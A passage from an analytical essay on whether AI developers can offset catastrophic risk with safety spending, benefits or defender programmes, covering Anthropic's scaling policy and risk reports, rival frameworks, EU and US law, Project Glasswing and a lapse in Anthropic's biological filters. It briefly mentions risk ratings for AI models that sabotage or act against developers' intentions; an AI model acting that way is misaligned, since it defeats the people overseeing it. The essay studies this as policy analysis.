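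Gan's model supports the opposite pattern, in which the safety share starts high and falls over time, because knowledge lasts and the danger eventually ends. In the model, starting high achieves nearly 7 percentage points more than a constant share at the same cost to customers. The disagreement about timing is a reason to treat any fixed share as a minimum and review it often. Neither calculation supports letting a developer take more risk because it has met the share.

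### Whether spending measures risk reduction

Five of Jones's cases show that spending can be a poor measure of risk. Each case starts from a 1% chance of extinction, and the spending in each row is the best policy for that case.

| What the case assumes | Share of GDP spent each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---:|---:|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Spending is less effective | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| Spending is more effective | 12.5% | 0.57% |
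| Spending can eliminate at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| Spending can eliminate at most 80% of the risk | 20.8% | 0.39% |

When safety spending is more effective than in the baseline, society spends less and ends up safer. A regulator who gave credit for every dollar spent would therefore reward the less effective programme. Developers could also earn more credit by paying higher salaries or running wasteful experiments, as long as they charged the expense to the safety department.

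A regulator can still use spending figures to detect neglect, because a developer that spends almost nothing on safety research is unlikely to produce much of it. To award credit for an offset, however, the regulator would have to know how much a particular piece of work reduces the danger. Gan lists this among the measurements needed to test the model, and notes that counting publications or evaluation tasks cannot replace it.

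### Safety research that also advances capability

Some safety research makes AI more capable. A method that helps a model follow instructions reliably may prevent dangerous mistakes but also make the model better at long, difficult tasks. In the earlier formula, with *a* at 1 and *b* at 0.5, a project that raises capability by 10% has to raise safety knowledge by 21% to keep risk from rising.

If the project raises safety knowledge by only 15%, a regulator who looked only at the safety results would credit it with lowering risk by about 7%. But the project also increases capability, and its net effect is to raise risk by nearly 3%. It should therefore earn no credit against another risk, even if every researcher involved sincerely considers it safety research.

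Some safety research that also advances capabilities should still earn credit. Companies are more likely to adopt a safety method that also improves their products, and a method can lower risk overall even if it makes models somewhat more capable. The regulator should count both effects and credit only the net reduction in risk. It should also check additionality, meaning whether the research depends on the offset, since a developer would probably fund commercially useful research anyway.

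Gan tests a case in which each unit of safety compute also advances capability as much as a fifth of a unit of capability research. Not knowing about this effect in advance matters much more to the regulator than not knowing how productive safety research is. The fixed rule can leave the probability of catastrophe nearly 6 percentage points higher than an informed choice would, because customers lose less than expected from safety work that also speeds up progress, so the regulator could have required more of it.

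In the model, the plan is to finish the AI anyway, and faster progress counts as a saving for customers. A regulator considering an offset would have to count that progress as part of the risk the developer must compensate for.

The regulator would also need records that developers don't yet keep. Anthropic estimated that about 6% of its research compute went to safety in one week of 2026, but Gan notes that the estimate relied on best-effort labels. Anthropic also plans its compute as a single pool and doesn't assess it by individual workload. Cloud providers can often tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, but safety research is harder to distinguish from capability research. If safety compute earned credit, developers would have a reason to label any project as safety research if it could plausibly qualify.

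## What AI developers' policies and AI laws now allow

Anthropic's safety policy lets the company weigh the benefits of its work, including safety research, against the risks of its models, but gives it no credit for safety compute or any other spending. AI laws mostly require developers to publish how they manage risk, and they leave many questions about offsets to the developers.

### From required safeguards to weighing benefits

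The early versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023 to 2025, worked much like a baseline. Anthropic set *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which a model needs stronger protection, and listed the safeguards for each. Version 2.2, from May 2025, required ASL-3 protections for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons.

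If Anthropic couldn't put those protections in place immediately, it could use quicker or simpler measures that provided "the same level of assurance". This resembles the aviation rule that lets a better slide compensate for a narrow exit. If none were available, Anthropic promised to withdraw the model, or to delete its weights if it couldn't secure them. It would also pause training any equally capable model until its security was good enough. Nothing in version 2.2 let the company skip these steps because a model was useful.

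Anthropic considered offsets when deciding where to set thresholds. It justified its threshold for biological weapons partly on the grounds that there was "no clear reason to expect an offsetting improvement in defensive capabilities". It set no threshold for cyberattacks, and noted that stronger safeguards might be unnecessary if defenders could use the same capabilities. In both cases Anthropic judged whether the technology favours attackers or defenders, but it did not give developers credit for helping defenders.

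In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this system with version 3.0. Version 3.4, which took effect in July, separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for known types of chemical and biological weapons. For more advanced capabilities, Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that its models won't contribute to a catastrophe, but says it can't commit to meeting that standard alone.

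The policy also requires a Risk Report every three to six months. For each main hazard, Anthropic has to estimate the residual risk and describe its safeguards. It then makes a "risk-benefit determination", explaining whether the benefits justify the risks, and why. The policy doesn't limit which benefits count or specify a currency, a trading ratio or a risk cap, so in principle any kind of benefit could justify any kind of risk.

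The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision. They then send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders with no financial stake in the company.

### When Anthropic can point to its rivals

Anthropic has to do more if it concludes that the industry's total risk is high but wants to go ahead partly because its own models add little to the danger. It must then publish a marginal risk analysis that covers four subjects:

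- how its models and safeguards compare with those of its competitors
- how much the comparison influenced its assessment
- the benefits of keeping its current models or building better ones, including its ability to contribute to safety research and policy
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

If the marginal risk analysis plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. Decisions that rest on benefits alone don't need this extra approval. For example, if Anthropic concluded that a model was very dangerous but that its medical uses justified the danger, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve that decision themselves and inform the board and the Trust afterwards.

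Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal risk is small. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) defines absolute risk as the risk that would exist if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. Under this definition, five companies can't each blame the other four, because each has to assume that the others behave as it does. However, the policy requires Anthropic only to disclose a high absolute risk, not to stop.

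### The collective-action argument

Anthropic's main reason for abandoning its earlier commitments is that the risk to the world depends on what all developers do. If a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to study the most advanced models and influence policy. As of July 2026, Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

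An invented example shows how strong this argument can be. Suppose a careful developer adds 10 expected deaths a year and two careless rivals add 30 each, for a total of 70. If the careful developer stops, its customers, staff and investors may move to the rivals. If this raises the rivals' combined risk by a fifth, from 60 to 72, the pause adds two expected deaths a year.

Safety research strengthens the argument. Suppose the careful developer, if it continues, publishes research that reduces its rivals' risk by a tenth. The total risk then falls to 64, compared with 66 if the developer stops and its rivals' risk rises by only a tenth.

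Careful developer continues: 10 + 27 + 27 = 64  
Careful developer stops: 33 + 33 = 66

This reduction in the rivals' risk would be a real offset. If it required access to the most advanced models, anyone else would find it unusually hard to provide.

But the result depends on what the rivals would do without the careful developer. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a detailed review of Anthropic's August report, the AI blogger thezvi (2026) argues that companies push harder when they fall behind, and that Anthropic's progress has strongly affected OpenAI in particular. If competition with the careful developer had raised each rival's risk from 25 to 30, the total could eventually fall from 70 to 50 if that developer stopped. Each developer is also likely to think of itself as the careful one.

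Rivals sometimes hold back. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities. At the time, Anthropic was using its unreleased Model 2 heavily for coding and other internal work.

The collective-action argument also applies mainly to stopping development altogether. A company that would fall behind if it paused for a year might still keep up if it spent an extra month on testing or added a filter that annoys some customers. The argument justifies skipping such a measure only if the measure would seriously weaken the company's position.

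Anthropic tries to limit the argument with commitments that depend on its competitors. If it has a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If every competitor that has or will soon have such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will match or exceed those measures, and delay if it has to. If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay.

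The first two commitments apply only to models that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably include automation. A company could have a clear lead well before then, when it might lose less by delaying and have more time for safety work.

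### The benefits in the February 2026 report

The February report was the first under the new policy. In it, Anthropic rated all four of its main risks low or very low and concluded that its work passed a "societal cost-benefit test". The benefits therefore had little risk to outweigh, but Anthropic wrote that the section on benefits might become "more load-bearing" if the risks rose.

It listed three broad kinds of benefit. The first is especially useful applications of AI. Anthropic gave nonprofits discounts of 70–75% on some products and built tools that connect its models to scientific literature. More than 10,000 scientists had used these tools in the previous 28 days.

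The second is making safety measures practical for others. Anthropic cited training and testing methods that other developers now use, and published techniques for blocking misuse and preventing theft of model weights. It argued that a frontier company is best placed to develop such measures because it has to make them cheap enough to use in a competitive business. If Anthropic is right, its work could pass the test from the Indian wind farm example, since a smaller company couldn't easily have done the same work without credit.

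The third kind of benefit is information. Anthropic publishes the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, shares data on how people use AI, and advises governments. It mentioned supporting SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, and analyzing an earlier bill.

The discounts and scientific tools are benefits rather than offsets. The published safety methods and the policy advice could be offsets, though the advice's effect is much harder to trace. Anthropic grouped all of these under one heading and didn't estimate how much any of them reduced risk.

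Anthropic did try to exclude benefits that the AI industry would provide without it, which is a form of additionality. But it treated the corresponding harm differently. It acknowledged that it may speed up other developers, who may lack its safeguards. They can copy its models' outputs, learn from its techniques, or attract more investment because it has shown that AI is profitable. Anthropic called this a meaningful caveat to its low risk ratings and said it wasn't obvious whether faster AI progress increased or reduced risk overall.

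Faster AI progress leaves less time for safety research and regulation, but it could help democracies keep their lead over authoritarian governments. Whichever effect matters more, a cost-benefit test that counts a company's influence on its rivals' safeguards should also count its influence on how fast they develop AI.

### What changed in August 2026

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* dates the second report to 14 August and says it covers the period up to 15 July. Three of the four ratings went up, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

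| Hazard | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI models that sabotage or otherwise act against their developers' intentions | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research | Very low | Low |
| Known types of chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| New types of chemical or biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

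Anthropic raised the first rating mainly because it had become less certain about the risk. It later attributed this added uncertainty to recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity tests. It thought its existing arguments would probably still support a rating of "very low" but chose the more cautious rating.

On automated research, Anthropic said that AI had made its work significantly faster, though probably not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. It was less confident in this estimate than before because its most concrete tests had begun to *saturate*, meaning models scored too well for the tests to detect further improvement. It also began to act as though its models could significantly help people make known types of weapons.

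Anthropic again concluded that its work passed the societal cost-benefit test, but acknowledged that the balance could shift as its models improved. thezvi reports that its longer list of benefits included early access for defenders, its refusal to allow some uses of its models in surveillance and autonomous weapons, and its support for SB 53 and Illinois' SB 315. The list also included Anthropic's safeguards, its research on alignment and the welfare of AI models, and the information it publishes about risk.

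Counting the safeguards as a benefit risks counting them twice. Suppose a model would add 100 expected deaths a year without filters and 20 with them. Anthropic's rating is supposed to describe the residual risk, which is 20 deaths a year. If the company then counts the 80 deaths that the filters prevent as a benefit, the model appears to save 60 lives a year, although it still adds 20 deaths. The safeguards count as a separate benefit only to the extent that they reduce risk elsewhere, for instance because other developers copy them.

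### Objections to Anthropic's method

A company that wants to release a model has an incentive to overestimate the model's benefits. thezvi sees some merit in Anthropic's case but says that the company can't be objective about it. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report, but it didn't request one for the August report. Anthropic's policy requires an external review only if the report covers a highly capable model and omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk.

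In May, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, found that the February report's section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that most of Anthropic's tests for autonomy had become too easy for the models. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to show that its best model couldn't easily replace its entry-level researchers.

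Sixteen opinions are weak evidence for such an important claim. If one in six employees thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher, a random sample of 16 would still include none of them about 5% of the time. The employees might also share blind spots or have a financial interest in the answer. None of this shows that the rating was wrong, and Anthropic says METR's later tests of newer models were consistent with Anthropic's own assessment of how much those models speed up research. But any claim that benefits outweigh a risk is weak if the evidence for the risk rating is weak.

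Anthropic estimates some of the risks in numbers. According to thezvi, the estimates it cites for the probability of a catastrophe from a new biological weapon range from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, a 400-fold difference. Suppose the catastrophe would kill 100 million people, and AI models raised its probability by a tenth.

Lowest estimate: 100 million × 1/20,000 × 1/10 = 500 expected deaths a decade  
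Highest estimate: 100 million × 1/50 × 1/10 = 200,000 expected deaths a decade

Better tools for biologists might easily save 50 lives a year, but saving 20,000 would be a major achievement. The February report includes no estimate of benefits to compare with either figure. A cost-benefit test without numbers can still be informative if one side is clearly much larger, but with a range this wide, it isn't clear which side is larger.

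The benefits also differ in kind from the harms, since a discount for a nonprofit doesn't protect anyone from a pandemic. Like the hospital repairs, they often go to people other than those at risk. Anthropic could reply that new medicines and better safety practices would eventually help almost everyone, which may be true, but the company would have to show that these benefits reach the people at risk soon enough to matter.

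Anthropic can also change its own thresholds. In May 2026 it revised its threshold for new biological weapons, and in July its threshold for automated research. The July change allows a kind of netting. Suppose a model would double the rate of progress, but slower growth in computing power would halve it. Anthropic now says that such a model wouldn't cross the threshold, because progress would be no faster than before. This is reasonable if the purpose is to detect runaway acceleration, but the slowdown might end within a year while the model remained in use.

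thezvi would prefer companies to honour a threshold even when they think a particular case shouldn't count, because commitments exist for such cases. Anthropic's position is that detailed lists of safeguards for future models proved too rigid. A company can't know in 2023 which filters will work in 2026, and it would be wasteful to keep an outdated rule for the sake of consistency. The two positions are compatible if an outside body has to approve changes that make a threshold easier to satisfy. Under the current policy, the board approves changes after consulting the Trust.

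Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing its reasoning, which lets outsiders criticise its cost-benefit test. Every company that releases a dangerous product judges whether the release is worthwhile, and many do so in private. Although thezvi disagrees with much of the August report, he thinks it revealed a lot of information that Anthropic didn't have to disclose, including embarrassing mistakes.

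### Clauses about careless competitors at other companies

Even before 2026, Anthropic said in a footnote to version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and invest significantly in persuading the US government to act.

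The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a more detailed clause. It allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if the company rigorously confirms that another developer has released a highly dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

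Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of attempts to get help with a weapon, and a rival's stop only 50%. If the two models are equally capable and easy to access, most people who fail with OpenAI's model will try the other one. OpenAI's stronger safeguards then prevent little harm, and the clause might allow it to reduce them to 51%. The argument fails if the rival's model is less capable or is available in fewer countries. It also fails if the rival withdraws its model, so OpenAI would then have to restore its safeguards quickly.

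The requirement to stay ahead of the rival prevents two companies from taking turns undercutting each other. But it doesn't stop the least careful company from lowering the standard for everyone else. If five developers had this clause and a sixth ignored safety, each of the five could reduce its safeguards to slightly above the sixth's, provided it judged that the overall risk wouldn't meaningfully rise.

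The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework included a broader reservation. It presented its mitigations as recommendations for the whole industry and said that Google DeepMind's own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. This gives Google DeepMind more freedom than OpenAI's clause gives OpenAI, because it can apply even if no other developer has released anything dangerous.

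Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, builds the comparison into the definition of its highest risk category. A model belongs there if it would uniquely enable someone to carry out a catastrophic scenario and Meta can't mitigate the risk. If people could already do the same thing with another company's model, Meta's model wouldn't uniquely enable it. Meta therefore considers marginal risk when it classifies a model, whereas OpenAI considers it when deciding whether to relax safeguards that its framework would otherwise require.

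None of these clauses is an offset, because none requires the developer to reduce risk in return for weaker safeguards. Anthropic's old promise to lobby for regulation came closest, because successful lobbying could reduce the risk from every developer. But Anthropic could lower its safeguards whether or not the lobbying succeeded.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate *systemic risks*, large-scale risks to things such as public health and safety. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives these companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. Its safety chapter names four risks that they must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

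A company that signs the chapter has to define criteria for whether a risk is acceptable. It can go ahead with a model only if each identified risk and the overall risk are acceptable. This resembles combining separate caps with a limit on the total. A company couldn't use hospital repairs to make an unacceptable biological risk acceptable, however many lives the repairs saved.

The code gives no credit for safety spending or social benefits in this decision. However, companies choose their own criteria, within limits, and have to justify them. Reducing the same hazard could also affect the result. For instance, a developer that paid for vaccine stockpiles could argue for a lower estimate of its model's biological risk.

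The code lets a company do less testing if its model is at least as safe as a reference model with an acceptable level of risk. This differs from the clauses about careless competitors because a dangerous rival can't serve as the reference.

The AI Act allows fines for providers of general-purpose AI models of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. When the European Commission sets a fine, it must take into account any commitments the company made under a code of practice. Signing the code could therefore reduce a penalty, but the Act doesn't provide for reducing one in exchange for something like a grant to safety researchers.

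### American laws and the White House accord

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies much more on the companies' own rules. A large frontier developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks, applies safeguards and decides whether they are adequate. It can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for breaking its framework, failing to report a serious safety incident, or making certain false statements about risk.

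California's SB 53 doesn't specify whether benefits or safety spending can make up for a risk, so the answer may depend on the framework that the developer writes. A developer could violate the law by exceeding a strict limit on biological risk in its framework, but it might comply if the framework let it weigh that risk against the benefits of its products and it did so honestly. Anthropic addresses its SB 53 obligations in a separate document from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so the policy's risk-benefit determination doesn't automatically become part of the framework that California enforces.

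SB 53 allows one narrow comparison. It excludes the risk from information that is already publicly available in a substantially similar form, but only if the source isn't another AI model of the same general kind. For example, a developer can cite a public textbook but not a rival's chatbot. This prevents the industry from using its earlier releases as a reason to ignore the danger from later ones.

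The law also doesn't mention offsets for violations. Penalties depend on the severity of the violation, so a company that quickly limited the damage might argue for a smaller penalty. A company that failed to report an incident and then paid for unrelated research would have a much weaker argument.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a frontier model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. American courts often decide whether a risk is unreasonable by comparing the danger with the burden of avoiding it, and sometimes with the usefulness of the product. A developer could therefore have argued in its defence that the model's benefits justified the risk, and a judge rather than its chief executive would have decided whether they did.

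The governor and legislature later dropped that ban and brought the law closer to California's. It now mainly requires developers to publish frameworks and report incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like SB 53, it doesn't provide for offsets.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on advanced AI. The Associated Press and other news organisations reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The reported commitments don't set a risk limit that a company could use offsets to meet. The accord is also voluntary and has no legal force, so a company that broke it wouldn't face a legal penalty that an offset could reduce.

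| Text | Can benefits or spending count against a risk? | Can they count against a violation? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice and AI Act | No provision for it, and each risk must be acceptable separately | No provision for it, though commitments under the code can affect a fine |
| California's SB 53 | Silent, and depends partly on the developer's own framework | Silent |
| New York's RAISE Act | Silent, and depends partly on the developer's own framework | Silent |
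| White House accord | No reported risk limit to trade against | No legal penalty to reduce |

Complying with a safety law can work as a credit if it protects a company from lawsuits. A developer that published every required document could then avoid paying people its model harmed. In its June 2026 proposal for AI legislation, Anthropic (2026) argued that compliance with federal rules shouldn't by itself give a company immunity or a presumption against liability under state law. Under this proposal, a developer that met every federal requirement could still have to compensate the victims of an attack if a state court found it liable.

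## Cases from 2026 of compensating measures and failed safeguards

These laws would give a regulator little guidance if a developer asked for credit. In 2026, developers took several measures they could seek credit for and disclosed failures they might want that credit to cover. Five questions apply to each case. Does the measure address the same hazard? Does it protect the people exposed? Does it act in time? Has anyone measured its effect? Would it have happened anyway?

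Four cases can't establish how often such measures work. They are public because a company or a victim disclosed them, so they exclude failures that nobody noticed. No developer asked a regulator for credit in any of them, so they also can't show how developers would behave if credit were available.

### Early access for defenders

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April because Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. About 50 organisations got access at first. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company donated $2.5 million to two open-source security groups through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Participants receive usage credits for a trial period, then pay $125 for every million tokens (short pieces of text) the model writes.

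In June, Anthropic added roughly 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, its cybersecurity program. They are in more than 15 countries and include providers of power, water and healthcare. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also got access. Business customers could begin scanning their own code with a newer model in August, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). On 6 October, Anthropic opened three levels of access to qualifying security professionals.

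OpenAI launched a similar programme, Daybreak, in May, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program*. On 10 August, OpenAI split it into two tiers. Daybreak Blue removes some filters from general models for defensive work, and Daybreak Red gives access to specialised models such as GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives no number of participants, but TestingCatalog reports OpenAI was widening a related programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI says GPT-5.6-Cyber found more than 400 flaws in the core of one popular operating system, but the only fix OpenAI identifies is one Google made to Chrome.

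These programmes come closer to a like-for-like offset than the other measures below. If Mythos finds a flaw in a web browser, an attacker with an equally capable model could find it too, and one patch stops both from using it. The regulator doesn't need to weigh cyberattacks against pandemics, because the harm and the repair concern the same code.

Giving defenders access also adds some risk. In OpenAI's test, GPT-5.6-Cyber carried out 95% of requests involving advanced attack techniques, compared with 1.5% for the ordinary model. OpenAI verifies and monitors its users, but a stolen Daybreak Red account would be far more useful to a criminal than an ordinary account. A regulator would have to subtract that risk from any credit it gives for defender access.

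### How many flaws defenders fixed

Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May, according to its first update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and it publishes a running count of the flaws it finds there. In the figures for fixes below, the May figure comes from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, and the later ones come from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

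| Date in 2026 | Findings in open-source code | Marked as fixed |
|---|---:|---:|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 97 |
| 8 September | 26,153 | 202 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 217 |

Patrick Garrity, who compiled the later figures for VulnCheck, a security company, calls the result a staggering failure. But the figure of 217 fixes is too low for the whole project, because Anthropic's public list appears to leave out the partners' own code. Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos. Garrity traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, about twice as many as the list marks as fixed. Many of the 37,966 findings may also not be real flaws. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in early October Anthropic had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 findings.

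Fixes for software vulnerabilities lag far behind discoveries. Volunteers maintain much open-source software, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program cURL, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had assessed by early November, 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were low-severity. Anthropic says that 94.2% of the findings it has checked are real. The two figures may describe different groups of reports, since Anthropic now sends some findings to maintainers without checking them first. Skipping that check saves Anthropic's staff time but takes up the maintainers' time.

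Companies can fix their own code much faster. Customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. Anthropic has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, quoted in Birchtree's *AI thinks different*. Those repairs protect Anthropic's models from theft, so they are mitigation at source. Repairs that could count as an offset usually require someone else to do part of the work.

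A count of fixes still doesn't measure how many attacks the fixes prevented. Garrity found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws, and he takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. It could equally mean that defenders fixed the flaws before attackers could use them. A randomised trial, like the one suggested earlier for hospital repairs, could distinguish between these explanations.

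### Whether the patches came early enough to earn credit

In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within six to 12 months. Defenders therefore had a limited head start. A report by three security organisations, cited by CyberScoop, warned that attackers using AI would probably overwhelm defenders in the near term.

The head start also limits how much of the improvement is additional. Suppose a maintainer fixes a flaw in June that another company's model would have led her to fix in September. The early fix should be credited with only three months of protection, even if people use the software for another ten years. Anthropic's list contained two duplicate findings in September and 1,670 in November. Garrity thinks the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find and fix the flaw first.

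Anthropic has also increasingly seen others find the same software flaws it does. From January 2027 it will publish details of serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, instead of 90, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). Waiting longer makes less sense if attackers are likely to find the flaw anyway. But if a maintainer can't meet the deadline, Anthropic may publish the details before a patch exists, which would leave the software's users worse off than under the old deadline. Anthropic will agree on longer schedules for software that is hard to update, including in critical infrastructure.

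Commercial motives raise a further question about additionality. Participants who come to depend on Mythos during the trial may become paying customers. Anthropic may also have had to work with outside defenders to prepare a safe release. These motives don't make the patches less useful, but they make it harder to argue that Anthropic would have helped only in return for credit against a risk elsewhere.

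About 200 organisations had been offered access to Mythos Preview by June, while Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced tools. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, pointed out that the restricted release was bad news for anyone who wasn't a trusted partner. A small hospital can still benefit when a partner patches software the hospital uses, but only if somebody at the hospital installs the update. A hospital with old software and no security staff might get no protection from thousands of patches, although it would be one of the easiest targets for an attacker with a similar model.

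### Money and proposals for public resilience

Developers have announced large sums for resilience, but the sums differ a lot in what they commit a company to do.

| Measure | Amount | Status |
|---|---:|---|
| Anthropic's donations to open-source security groups | $4 million | Paid |
| Usage credits under Project Glasswing | Up to $100 million | Committed, for use of Anthropic's own model |
| Anthropic's Defender Advantage Fund | $35 million in credits | Launched in August, with the first recipients still to be named |
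| OpenAI Foundation grants | $1 billion | Pledged in March for four areas, one of which is AI resilience |
| Resilience measures in Anthropic's June framework | No sum | Proposed, mostly for governments to fund |

Credits are worth less to a regulator than their face value. If running a model costs Anthropic 40 cents for every dollar it charges, $35 million in credits costs the company $14 million. The credits can still do a lot of good if maintainers use them well, but a maintainer who mostly needs another programmer to write patches can't hire one with credits.

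In its June framework, Anthropic proposed that governments stockpile reusable respirators for essential workers, screen orders for synthetic DNA, monitor for new pathogens and invest in antiviral drugs that work against many viruses. For cyber defence, it called for engineers to help water utilities, school districts and regional hospitals that can't protect themselves. It also wanted public agencies to handle 10 to 100 times as many flaw reports as they do now, each in less than seven days.

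Many of these measures would reduce the same hazards as safeguards on a model. If governments distributed respirators widely enough, they could protect the people at risk from an engineered virus, whichever company's model had helped to make it. Help for regional hospitals would reach some of the organisations that Glasswing misses.

However, the biological measures would probably come too late to offset the risk from current models. Anthropic itself says that stockpiles and monitoring systems take years to build. Giving credit in 2026 for a stockpile that a government might finish in 2030 would leave people exposed for four years.

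Advocacy is even harder to credit than spending. Suppose a developer's lobbying raises the chance that a legislature funds a stockpile from 20% to 25%. The developer could claim at most 5% of the benefit the stockpile would have if funded, and nobody could measure that increase in probability reliably. Epidemiologists were also asking for such measures long before frontier AI, and Anthropic acknowledges that many of them are worth taking however AI develops.

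In the framework, Anthropic describes resilience as a complement to developers' duties, which would include testing for dangerous capabilities and protecting against theft. Developers would have to report the risk that remains after their own safeguards, and an agency could act if that risk was too high. The framework has no provision for developers to offset the reported risk with donations.

### A failed biological safeguard at Anthropic

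From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. The Next Web, citing Anthropic's August risk report, reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors chose these contractors, many of them without screening that would have stopped even a relatively unskilled person who wanted to make a weapon. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the filters and the records of what they would have caught.

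This breached a baseline, though one Anthropic had set itself. Its ASL-3 protections allowed exemptions for trusted users, but 50,000 people it hadn't vetted could hardly count as trusted.

The gap ended in April. Anthropic then used one of its models to search the old exchanges, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic staff and about 378 from *red-teaming*, in which testers deliberately try to get harmful answers. Staff read all of the remaining 62, plus 30 random red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

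That conclusion is plausible, but the check on red-teaming was limited. Anthropic acknowledged that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job as a red-teamer, and their harmful questions would have looked like normal work. Even if a random sample of 30 transcripts contained no bad ones, up to about 34 of the 378 could still be bad, at the usual 95% confidence level. The search could also have missed bad transcripts.

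Turning the filters back on protects against new misuse. A full repair would also restore the missing records and improve the vendors' screening, but The Next Web's account doesn't establish whether Anthropic did either. In a separate incident, a few contractors got unauthorised access to several models, including, for about two weeks, Mythos Preview without its biological filters. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

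Anthropic's February report overlooked the contractor platforms. The company now says the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons was already low in February, rather than very low, so the apparent rise in the August rating was at least partly a correction.

The patches from Project Glasswing don't make up for this failure, because they reduce the risk of cyberattacks, while the missing filters increased the risk of biological attacks. Anthropic could have both run the filters and helped defenders, much as the cancer researchers could have given patients the drug without the biopsy. Even a regulator who accepted trades between the two hazards couldn't have approved this trade, because Anthropic didn't know the filters were missing when it weighed benefits and risks in February.

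If a company could offset a missing filter with unrelated benefits such as patches, it would also have less incentive to look for other gaps. Anthropic says that this discovery makes it more likely that similar problems exist that it doesn't know about. A regulator could still treat a company more leniently for disclosing a failure. Anthropic says it disclosed this one partly so that other developers would check for the same gap, which could reduce risk elsewhere. But any credit should reduce only the penalty, not the duty to repair the failure, as with an environmental project in a settlement.

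### OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face intrusion

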